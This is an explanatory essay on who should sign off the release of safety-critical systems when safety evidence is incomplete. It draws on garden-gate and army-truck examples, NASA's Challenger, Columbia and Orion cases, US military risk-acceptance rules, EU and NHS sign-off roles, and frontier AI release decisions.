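# Who should sign off the release of a safety-critical system when the safety evidence is incomplete

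## What a release sign-off decides

A release sign-off is the formal approval that lets a safety-critical system go into real use. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, or do harm on a similar scale. Aircraft, medicines and spacecraft are examples, and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now raise the same concerns. Release means making a system available for real use, even if only to a few selected customers or the staff of the organisation that built it. The release authority is the person or body that must give formal approval first. For a new medicine, this is usually a government regulator; for a crewed spaceflight, a senior official of the space agency; and for an AI model, in most cases, the leadership of the company that made it.

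The release authority relies on safety evidence, meaning the tests, analyses and operating experience that bear on whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence is nearly always incomplete when the authority has to decide whether to release the system. A single signature often covers four acts: finding the facts, judging whether they meet the standard, accepting the remaining risk, and authorising release.

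### Four acts behind one signature

In a hypothetical case, a small firm wants to sell a motorised garden gate. The gate's main danger is that it can close on a child. The safety standard in this example requires the gate to stop and reverse before it presses on an obstacle with more than 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40-kilogram load.

To find the facts about a gate, an engineer closes it on a force gauge 200 times in the workshop and records the readings, none of them above 310 newtons. Judging those facts against the standard means comparing 310 newtons with the 400-newton limit, and also deciding whether 200 closings in a warm workshop can support a claim about a gate that will stand outdoors. Even if the gate passes, a toddler lying on the drive could end up beneath the rubber strip that senses contact. A flashing light and a warning in the manual make such an accident less likely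 but don't rule it out, so someone has to decide whether the firm will sell gates that carry this danger. Authorising release means giving the order to ship, and that decision depends partly on matters the force test doesn't cover, such as whether the law allows the sale and whether installers know how to fit the gate.

Judging that a system meets the standard, accepting its remaining risk and authorising its release are separate acts that can have different outcomes. A gate may meet the standard and still carry a risk that the firm's director refuses to accept, perhaps because nobody who wrote the standard considered toddlers lying on drives. The director may also accept the risk but hold the gate back because the installers are not ready. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), treats technical support, permission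 under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept residual risk as separate conditions, none of which establishes the others. An organisation may also authorise less than it could technically support. The worst combination is a release that someone authorised although nobody accepted the risk, because the risk is still there and after an accident no one can explain why it had seemed worth taking.

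American federal agencies deliberately combine two of the acts in one document. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *authorization to operate* as a senior official's decision to authorise the operation of an information system and explicitly accept the risk. This risk extends to individuals, other organisations and the nation, so the official accepts it partly on behalf of people who have not signed anything. Another definition in the same glossary describes a formal declaration that the system may operate "at an acceptable level of risk", but does not mention anyone accepting that risk. An official who accepts a risk agrees to answer for it, which goes further than stating an opinion that it is acceptable.

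If the gate's designer works alone, she performs all four acts, perhaps in a single afternoon. She knows the gate better than anyone, but she also needs the money, so she will be tempted to blame the gauge for a stray reading of 430 newtons. A larger firm can divide the acts among four people: a test engineer measures, an outside inspector judges compliance, the managing director accepts the remaining risk, and the head of operations orders the shipment. Nobody then judges their own work, but a hazard can still go unchecked. For example, the engineer assumes that the inspector will ask about frost, the inspector looks only at the results in the file, and the director takes "complies" to mean "safe".

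NASA divided these acts in roughly this way after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. The Orion capsule returned with pieces of charred material missing from its heat shield. Investigators identified the cause, and NASA reported that an independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed their work for three months and agreed with them. The agency still had to decide what to do about Artemis II, which was to carry a crew of four. Its heat shield was already built, so there were few options. The final decision on how to proceed lay with NASA's Administrator, according to *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss*, an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.

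### What each party knows and stands to lose

At least five parties have a stake in a release, though one organisation can play several of the parts.

| Party | Knows best | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The design, its weak points and the tests behind it | Sales and reputation after an accident; money and market position from every week of delay |
| Independent assessor | How similar systems fail, plus whatever the builder discloses | Professional standing, if a missed fault comes to light |
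| Release authority | Summaries of the evidence, and the pressures for and against waiting | Office, and sometimes legal liability, after an accident |
| Operator | The conditions of daily use | Its staff, its equipment and the service it provides |
| People exposed to the risk | Their own circumstances, and usually little about the system | Health or life; also any benefit that a delay withholds from them |

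The knowledge needed for a good decision is spread across these rows. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for firms that supply the armed forces, the contractor normally knows a lot about the engineering and how to control risk. The ministry knows how its forces will use the equipment, which other systems it will interact with in service, and how much risk is acceptable. A safety committee exists to combine their knowledge.

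The same standard separates judging compliance from accepting risk. The ministry expects a contractor always to be able to evaluate whether its product complies with the law and the relevant standards. But only an "accountable person", someone with the power to take executive decisions about safety, may judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That person must also judge whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which involves weighing it against the trouble, time and money that further reduction would take.

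Independence can limit what an auditor knows. The ministry appoints the independent safety auditor, so the auditor does not owe the job to the contractor being audited. But an outside auditor relies on the contractor for safety records. Although the contractor must give reasonable access to them, foreign export controls, for example, can keep some closed.

The losses in the table also arrive at different times. Delay causes the builder a certain and immediate loss, while an accident might happen only later, if at all, and most of the loss may fall on other people. The builder knows the system best but, even if honest, always has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably.

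### The safety case and the risk it leaves

In many industries the evidence reaches the release authority as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives set out what "safe enough" requires, the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the other three hold. For the garden gate, the scope might be use on level domestic driveways with a yearly service. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

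Passed tests are not yet a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they are the right tests and why they are enough. People also have to choose the safety objectives, because tests cannot supply them. In an illustrative sketch for an AI system, for example, Buhl and colleagues count the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.

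Typically the builder writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation checks it, and the decision-maker receives it, although a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. One protection is to look for results that would refute the argument. The Ministry of Defence calls these counter-evidence and requires contractors to use engineering methods that can detect them.

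Even a sound safety case leaves residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The ministry defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system can still hurt people. Risk acceptance is the formal decision to go ahead with a known residual risk, and organisations commonly require more senior people to sign for larger risks.

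The word "known" causes trouble when evidence is missing. If the gate firm knows from long experience that about one gate in 100,000 injures someone each year, the director can weigh that risk and accept it. But if nobody has tried the gate in frost, a director who signs the usual form accepts a risk of unknown size, and the form doesn't show the difference. The Ministry of Defence deals with this by requiring contractors to record any gap in the evidence in their report, along with a rationale for operating the system anyway and ways of mitigating the residual risk. A contractor who has no rationale should raise the matter with the ministry, so that the accountable person and the safety committee can help to close the gap.

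### Five ways for evidence to fall short

"Incomplete evidence" can describe very different situations, and the gate can illustrate all of them:

- A test not run: nobody has closed the gate on the force gauge in freezing weather.
- A test failed: in frost the gate pressed with 430 newtons, above the limit of 400.
- An ambiguous result: the gate once reversed with nothing in its way, and the engineer cannot tell whether the sensor misfired or a leaf touched it.
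- A result from conditions unlike real use: every trial used a rigid steel block, and a child's arm in a winter coat is soft.
- A question no available test can answer: will children make a game of riding the gate once it has become part of the street?

A failed test belongs in the list even though it adds information, because it seldom shows why the system failed. The engineer knows that the gate exceeded the limit in frost, but does not yet know why, how often this happens, or whether the same cause is at work in milder weather. The safety case has also lost a piece of supporting evidence.

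Ambiguous results are especially common in systems that choose their own actions. The Ministry of Defence notes that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of their design, and asks for each case to be analysed to determine whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence. Until that is done, the result is evidence neither for nor against safety, and a hurried organisation can easily treat it as harmless.

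Orion's heat shield shows how misleading a result from the wrong conditions can be. Before Artemis I, engineers tested the shield on the ground at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. These harsher tests concealed a fault, because strong heating formed a porous layer of char that let gas escape from inside the material. In the real re-entry, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and came back in. The gentler heating slowed the formation of char while the material went on producing gas, so pressure built up until the shield cracked. NASA found that patches that were already porous before re-entry had not cracked, which supported this explanation.

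The available tests also change over time. Improvements to the agency's arc jet facility, which blasts samples with very hot gas, later let engineers simulate the flight conditions more accurately and reproduce the cracking on the ground. This took time, but it let them answer a question in the laboratory that they previously could not. A release authority who is told that no test exists therefore has reason to ask whether one could exist in six months.

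### Why someone has to decide without complete evidence

Safety evidence is rarely complete, and more effort only partly solves this. A good design seldom fails seriously, so a trial of realistic length may contain no serious failures even if the danger is real. Some conditions occur only in service. Artemis I was itself a test flight, and the problem with its heat shield appeared only on the return from the Moon. Systems and their surroundings also change after testing. Finally, a safety case can address only the hazards that somebody has thought of.

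Delaying a release can also harm people. Each further month of trials delays a new medicine for patients it could help. A rule that every question must be answered before release would keep nearly everything out of use. An organisation can settle in advance who may decide while questions remain open, and what that person must know and write down before signing.

This problem is acute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce working software or operate a computer. Even the scope of a safety case is hard to define, because a frontier model, unlike the garden gate with its one stated use, may have millions of users who can ask it for almost anything. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that estimates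 of the risk of losing control of an AI system lack relevant historical data. They also find it unclear how to combine risks as different as cyberattacks, weapons assistance and discrimination into a single verdict on a model, or whether one unacceptable risk should determine that verdict.

In 2025, several AI developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the model afterwards.

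Aviation and frontier AI also divide these roles differently. Ziosi and colleagues observe that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas frontier AI companies apply their own thresholds. One company may thus set the standard, run the tests, judge the results, accept the risk and order the release, though it can give these tasks to different people. Under Amazon's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any result above the company's threshold to senior leaders, and senior leadership reviews the evidence on safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Outsiders can see when a system is released to the public, but developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that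 far less is known about how they decide to do so.

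## Choosing who signs

An organisation can give the final signature to the project manager, the chief engineer, an independent safety body, the chief executive or board, the operator who will run the system, a licensed individual, or a state regulator. The ideal signer would understand the system, be independent of anyone who wants it released, and have the power to delay the release. They would also be personally accountable for the decision and lose as much from a wrong refusal as from a wrong approval. No candidate meets all these conditions, so the choice depends on whose weaknesses would do the least harm.

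| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Power to delay | Personal accountability | Exposure to the costs of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Detailed and up to date | Very low | Good, until superiors object | Mostly for budget and deadlines | Feels delay at once; an accident may come years later |
| Chief engineer | Deepest on the design | Low if the project manager is the boss | Depends on rank | Professional reputation | Feels a failure more than a lost sale |
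| Independent safety body | Broad, but second-hand | High | Strong only if its approval is compulsory | Thin, because a group decides | Takes blame for accidents, seldom for lost benefits |
| Chief executive or board | Summaries | None from the business | Complete | High, though a board can spread it | Feels both, largely as money |
| Operator | Best on daily use | Free of the builder, but needs the system | Can decline to use it | To its own staff and customers | Feels both directly |
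| Licensed individual | Good within one speciality | Torn between employer and profession | Strong if the law requires the signature | Highest, since the licence is at stake | A wrong yes can end a career; any no can cost the job |
| State regulator | Broad across the industry | High, apart from political pressure | Complete within its legal powers | Institutional more than personal | Accidents have known victims; delays rarely do |

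The project manager is the most convenient person to sign, but the worst choice for large risks. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an American military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, makes the program manager accountable for credible reports on cost, schedule and performance. A manager who stops a release for safety therefore immediately does badly on the measures that superiors watch. For small risks, the manager's detailed knowledge matters more than this bias. If a general had to sign for every minor hazard, such as a sharp corner, the serious hazards would be overlooked among the trivial ones.

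A chief engineer who works for the project manager can raise objections only with the person who has the strongest reason to overrule them. NASA (2020) therefore has technical authorities, who are engineers and safety specialists with formal power over technical standards, and funds them separately from the projects they oversee. The project manager is still ultimately responsible for safe conduct.

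Independent bodies and regulators are more likely to err towards delay. After an accident everyone can see who approved the system, but when a patient dies waiting for a medicine, the death is seldom recorded as a result of the delay. But a regulator, unlike a signer inside a company, can hold all competitors to the same rule, so a firm that waits for a test result doesn't lose customers to one that didn't wait.

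Most AI developers leave the decision to the chief executive, who has the advantage of being able to move the deadline and pay for the missing test. But the chief executive depends on whoever writes the summary of the evidence.

Operators can take on part of the safety work themselves. For health software in England, the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes a split in which the manufacturer must tell the hospital which safety measures it is leaving to them, and the hospital must assess those measures and put them in place. Operators also know the consequences of going without the system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), if nobody can assess an aircraft in time, the airworthiness authorities are to give commanders a way to fly the mission with practical precautions. The commander is well placed to judge how badly the mission is needed, but not whether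 the aircraft is structurally sound.

### How the US military matches signatures to risks

The US military uses several signers and chooses among them by the size of the risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost from $1 million up to $10 million. On the probability scale, "remote" means unlikely but possible in the life of a single item, and "occasional" means likely to happen at some time in that life. The two ratings together give the risk level:

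| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", covers hazards that can no longer occur. Training, warnings and protective equipment are never enough to earn it.

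The Department of Defense's acquisition rule *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who may accept each level of risk. The program manager accepts Low and Medium risks, and the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious ones. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of an armed service or defence agency, or to the acquisition executive for the whole department. The responsible official must accept the risk before the hazard can reach people, equipment or the environment. This applies to test crews as well as troops in the field, so one system may need several acceptances.

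For Serious and High risks, the users' representative must also formally concur. When a system enters service, this is a command or agency the military has designated to speak for the users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must have the same seniority as the official who accepts the risk, so that a colonel does not have to contradict a general. According to a briefing in the conference papers of NDIA (2015), a US defence industry association, the rule lets operators and maintainers stop officials from accepting a risk they find unacceptable. Another NDIA briefing traces the requirement to a departmental memo of March 2007.

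These rules are still current, although some names have changed. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the latest version of the 2012 standard. In September 2026, the official list of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2020 acquisition rule without amendment. The Air Force's program executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026, and AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonyms in the Air Force's acquisition process guidance until the relevant policies change.

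### When missing tests move the signature

Suppose the army is buying a truck with a fuel line that runs close to the exhaust. If the line splits, the cab can catch fire and could kill someone inside, so the severity is catastrophic. The engineers rate the probability as remote because no line split in 18 months of trials. Catastrophic severity and remote probability make the risk Serious, and the program executive officer may accept a Serious risk if the users' representative agrees.

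A reviewer then asks about the trials and learns that every truck was new and was driven only in mild weather. The team had planned an endurance test in desert heat but dropped it when the test site closed for repairs. Nobody has examined a hose after five years of service, and several similar hoses on an older truck split at about that age. The engineers admit that they cannot support "unlikely" and change the rating to "occasional".

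The truck has not changed, and nobody has found a defect. But a hazard with catastrophic severity and occasional probability is a High risk, so the decision moves up to the component acquisition executive. The army must also find a users' representative of matching rank. The executive has more options than the previous signer, such as paying for the desert test, delaying the whole purchase or ordering a different route for the fuel line.

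The standard also describes what each rating means for a whole fleet. A remote mishap is unlikely but "can reasonably be expected to occur", while an occasional one will occur several times. The program executive officer would have been accepting that a cab might well burn somewhere if the rating were remote, but because it is occasional, the acquisition executive has to accept that several will.

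The signature moved up in this example, but the matrix has no row for "not tested". Under the standard, engineers should use representative figures on how often a mishap occurs if they have them, and the verbal descriptions if they don't. (For software, further criteria tie the risk level to required analysis and verification work.) A missing test therefore changes who signs only if someone raises the probability rating because of it. An engineer who leaves the rating at remote because "we have never seen one split" is treating the lack of a test as evidence of safety.

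### The reward for a low score

The person who assesses the hazards has a reason not to raise the rating. Under the acquisition rule, the lead systems engineer identifies and assesses hazards while working for the program manager. A higher rating means briefings for senior officials, negotiations with the users' representative, and possibly a delay that the manager must explain.

Lowering a risk's rating brings the largest reward when it moves the risk from Serious to Medium. If the truck's engineers call the fire improbable instead of remote, the risk becomes Medium, so the program manager can accept it without asking a superior, and the users lose their right to concur. The risk also becomes Medium if the engineers keep "remote" but argue that the crew would escape with permanent partial injuries, which makes the hazard critical. The program manager can accept 11 of the 20 combinations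 in the matrix, including hazards that could kill but are rated improbable.

A risk can be rated too low without anyone lying. "Unlikely, but possible" and "so unlikely" that one may assume it won't happen are close enough that an honest engineer under pressure can pick the more convenient one. A team can also divide one hazard into several. Fires starting in the fuel line, filter, pump and tank may each look improbable even when a cab fire from any cause does not.

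Some of the military's rules work against this. Each program must document the numbers behind its probability ratings and record its hazards and risk acceptances in a tracking system open to both the contractor and the government. Any change to the matrix needs formal approval. Major programs also undergo an independent technical risk assessment by a team that should be outside both the program and the chain of command above it. That team assesses how areas such as technology, software and manufacturing could affect cost, schedule and performance, but it does not have to rescore each safety hazard.

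Organisations can also move the boundary between risk levels. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local supplement for a U.S. Air Force test centre, treats a Serious software risk as High. This is more cautious, but it also makes the step up from Medium larger, so people are more tempted to keep a risk at Medium. It is better to have someone outside the program manager's staff rate the probability, or at least to let an outside engineer raise the rating.

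Sending the decision upwards does not guarantee a more cautious signer. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the new portfolio executives will each be the single accountable official in a chain that runs directly from the program manager, and that the reform aims to deliver equipment as quickly as possible. This makes accountability clearer, but the person who accepts Serious risks has also been told to deliver quickly.

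### Two people who sign in their own name

In medicine and health software, a named professional also signs. In the European Union, a regulator decides whether a medicine may go on the market, but every batch also needs a certificate from a Qualified Person, an individual who meets legal requirements for the job. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, sets out the rules. It took effect on 15 April 2016, and the translation by the Czech regulator SÚKL, *VYR-32 Pokyny pro správnou výrobní praxi* (2025), still follows it.

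The Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made the batch in full compliance with good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person must personally check only that the firm's licence permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. They must also ensure that another 21 points are in order, covering matters such as audits, test results, the supply chain and staff training. They may delegate this work to other people, but need continuing assurance that the firm's quality system is reliable.

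Annex 16 also allows a batch to be certified before investigations into it are finished, provided they have gone far enough to support certification. If something unexpected happened during manufacture or testing, the Qualified Person may still certify the batch, but only if the materials and the product meet their registered specifications and an assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. A batch of tablets that fails its specification cannot be certified under this exception, even if a hospital urgently needs it.

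A Qualified Person who refuses to certify a batch immediately blocks its sale. Until it is certified, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and the firm needs physical or electronic safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. Yet the Qualified Person works for the manufacturer or importer, which loses money if the batch stays in quarantine. The role works because the law makes the signature compulsory and limits what it covers. The Qualified Person judges whether a batch complies, and does not have to decide whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety over its lifetime.

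England's Clinical Safety Officer must answer a broader question, with less power to enforce the answer. Manufacturers of health IT systems must appoint one under the standard DCB0129, and hospitals and other care organisations appoint their own under its companion, DCB0160. The officer must be a clinician with a current professional registration. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks such as running hazard workshops, evaluating the evidence that clinical risks have been mitigated or accepted, and reviewing the safety case and hazard log. This work takes more clinical judgement than checking a batch against a specification. For example, an officer might have to decide whether a tired nurse would notice that a screen still shows the previous patient's allergies.

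8fold Governance's *What is DCB0129?*, a consultancy's guide, explains that the officer and top management both approve the safety documents. The officer can withhold approval, leaving the manufacturer without a properly approved safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says that a firm without an officer cannot be recognised as compliant. Some products also face an outside check, and NHS England's own Clinical Safety Group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" after a successful assessment.

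It is less clear how much the officer personally has at stake. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards* (2025), by Safehand, another consultancy, praises the need for a clinician's approval because it brings "a very personal sense of jeopardy". But Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* adds that top management, not the officer personally, is accountable for clinical safety. These can both be true, because careless approvals could still lose the officer their professional registration. A professional body grants that registration, so the employer cannot restore it. Unlike an ordinary employee, the officer therefore has this reason to refuse approval.

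The versions in force are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025) says NHS organisations must not buy software without assurance under DCB0129, or deploy it without assurance under DCB0160. The legal duty is weaker, as health and care bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a strict duty to comply and for extending it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only in future revisions of the standards. A consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, which still lists DCB0129 as active.

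Many organisations have not followed the standards. In August 2026, BMJ Group reported on a survey of 239 NHS trusts and care boards, which were using 14,848 digital health technologies. Of those technologies, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. Each organisation had, on average, about one full-time Clinical Safety Officer for some 60 products. The figures show that products commonly reach patients without the required paperwork, which is much less likely to happen with an uncertified batch of tablets. They don't prove that the software is dangerous or show how often an officer refused to sign. A survey by the officers' council, published by Digital Health (2025), found that a lack of funding and tight deadlines can turn compliance into box-ticking.

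### Should the people at risk decide?

The people who bear a risk seem the natural ones to decide whether to take it. They have the most to lose, and a distant official may accept the risk too readily because it falls on others. The argument is strongest when the same person receives the benefit and runs the risk, understands both, and can say no without affecting anyone else. A patient choosing between two approved medicines nearly meets these conditions.

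The truck's crew are less directly involved in this decision. The users' representative protects their interests to some extent, but for a High risk that representative is someone near the top of a service, who will never sit in the cab. The command is harmed by both kinds of error, because it loses soldiers if the truck burns and lacks transport if the truck is late. That makes it a better judge than the builder, though a commander who has waited years for new trucks may concur too easily.

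Even if the drivers could vote, their consent would be only as good as the evidence they received. A driver who accepts a "remote" chance of fire without hearing about the desert test has agreed to a different risk from the one they face. Letting the people at risk decide still requires an independent assessment, so that they know what has not been tested.

Refusing to release a system also puts people at risk. If a new medicine would save some patients and kill a few others, both groups have a claim to be heard, but often nobody can tell in advance which patients are in which group. Some of those who would benefit are not ill yet. Letting those who bear the risk decide doesn't settle who should sign when one group bears the risk of release and another bears the risk of delay.

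The hardest cases are those in which the people at risk cannot be consulted. A military drone flying over a town has no crew on board, but it could fall on a school. The residents below are too many to consult and change from hour to hour, and some are children. Giving each of them a veto would stop all flights, while a majority vote could let people across town who benefit from the flights outvote the one street under the approach path.

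The American airworthiness policy deals with this by giving the decision to officials, who must identify the risks to people on the ground and have them accepted at the appropriate level, even though no aircrew is in danger. The airworthiness organisation must also be independent enough of the acquisition program and operational influence to assess the aircraft objectively. This is sensible, but the users' representative speaks for the military, which wants the drone, and the residents have no representative of equal rank whose agreement the officials need. A civilian regulator could represent the residents, provided it had nothing to gain from the flights and had to publish its reasons.

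A patient cannot test a tablet for impurities or search a hospital's software for faults, so licensed professionals check on the patient's behalf: the Qualified Person for medicines and the Clinical Safety Officer for software. Their refusals need legal force because their employers may prefer quick approval.

The risk-bearer argument therefore supports a right to refuse more than a right to release. A crew that knows the evidence should be able to refuse to fly. But a crew that agrees to fly accepts the risk only for itself, and someone else must still be accountable for the risk to people on the ground.

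## Separating engineering judgement from the power to release

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Managers reversed the advice within hours. Nobody told the seven astronauts about the argument, so they had no chance to refuse to fly. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven died.

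### The call on the eve of the Challenger launch

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by William Rogers, reconstructed the evening from testimony. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between a booster's segments. At ignition the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had told NASA in 1985 that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds but had only a slight chance of doing so after 330. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to fill a gap, which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

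The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, engineers found jet-black grease between the rings, where hot gas had got past the first one. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, therefore recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, said that he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol had in effect blocked the launch.

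The engineers' data had weaknesses. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, cited two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig, not a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

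Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. One engineer sketched the joint again for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. Kilminster came back on the line and said that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. He signed a fax confirming the recommendation. Allan McDonald of Thiokol later told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. The commissioners concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

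Nobody on the call compared the temperatures of flights with and without O-ring damage, which would have helped most. The managers looked only at flights with damage, and those were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after the accident, but the data were available on the night, and no one needed a new test to see the pattern.

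Lund testified that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that they would not work, and it could not. Nobody could have, since the joints had held on every earlier flight, including those on which gas got past the first ring. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome, so reversing it led to a launch that the usual rule would have delayed.

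The officials who authorised the launch heard none of this. Mulloy telephoned the shuttle program's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the weather for the recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered them a matter for his own level and already settled. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had had that information.

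Boisjoly told the commissioners that he accepted management's right to hear engineers and then decide otherwise. Thiokol's managers could have reported openly that their engineers advised against launching and that management accepted the risk anyway, so that everyone above them could see the objection. Instead they replaced the engineering conclusion with one that suited the decision, and the man responsible for the original conclusion took part because he was also a manager. If the two roles are separate, a manager can still overrule the engineers, but only by leaving their findings unchanged.

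### NASA's second attempt

NASA set up a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but shuttle managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this left the engineers having to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, as it had before the Challenger launch. Columbia's seven astronauts died on re-entry.

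The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the organisational structure as well as the people. One programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety work, the technical requirements and the power to waive those requirements. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver to them.

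NASA's first version gave this power to named individuals. *Risky Business*, a May 2005 report in Government Executive magazine, describes how it worked before the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. The chief engineer, Rex Geveden, had issued personal warrants to 44 experts in particular spacecraft systems or disciplines. A project that could not meet a requirement had to ask for a waiver, and the relevant warrant holder could refuse it without consulting Geveden. The experts were funded separately, so project managers could not cut their budget. Shuttle managers still ran the launch, but they could not go ahead unless Geveden signed the flight readiness certificate. About 300 waivers awaited approval that spring, compared with some 6,000 associated with Columbia.

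Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost another large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. NASA grounded the fleet again for about a year. The warrant holders' independence could not make up for the fact that nobody yet understood well enough why foam came off the tank.

By the spring of 2006 NASA was replacing the warrants. The holders were individuals scattered across the agency, and some staff were confused about who controlled which requirements. The new Administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority to the regular engineering departments of NASA's centres and to a chief engineer for each project. The change was meant to make the organisation that knew a discipline responsible for its requirements, and to rebuild that knowledge across the agency. Griffin also gave the three parties under the Administrator different statements to sign. The technical authority certifies that the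 requirements, if met, will support safe operation. The project manager certifies that the spacecraft meets them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* give an example of when a technical authority can block a project's decision. An agency standard requires a pressure tank to have a certain safety factor, and a project adds extra margin because the tank uses new technology. If the project later switches to a well-understood titanium tank, its managers can drop the extra margin themselves. But they need a waiver from the technical authority to go below the agency's safety factor. The authority's ruling is binding, and the manager can accept it, appeal to the next level or withdraw the request.

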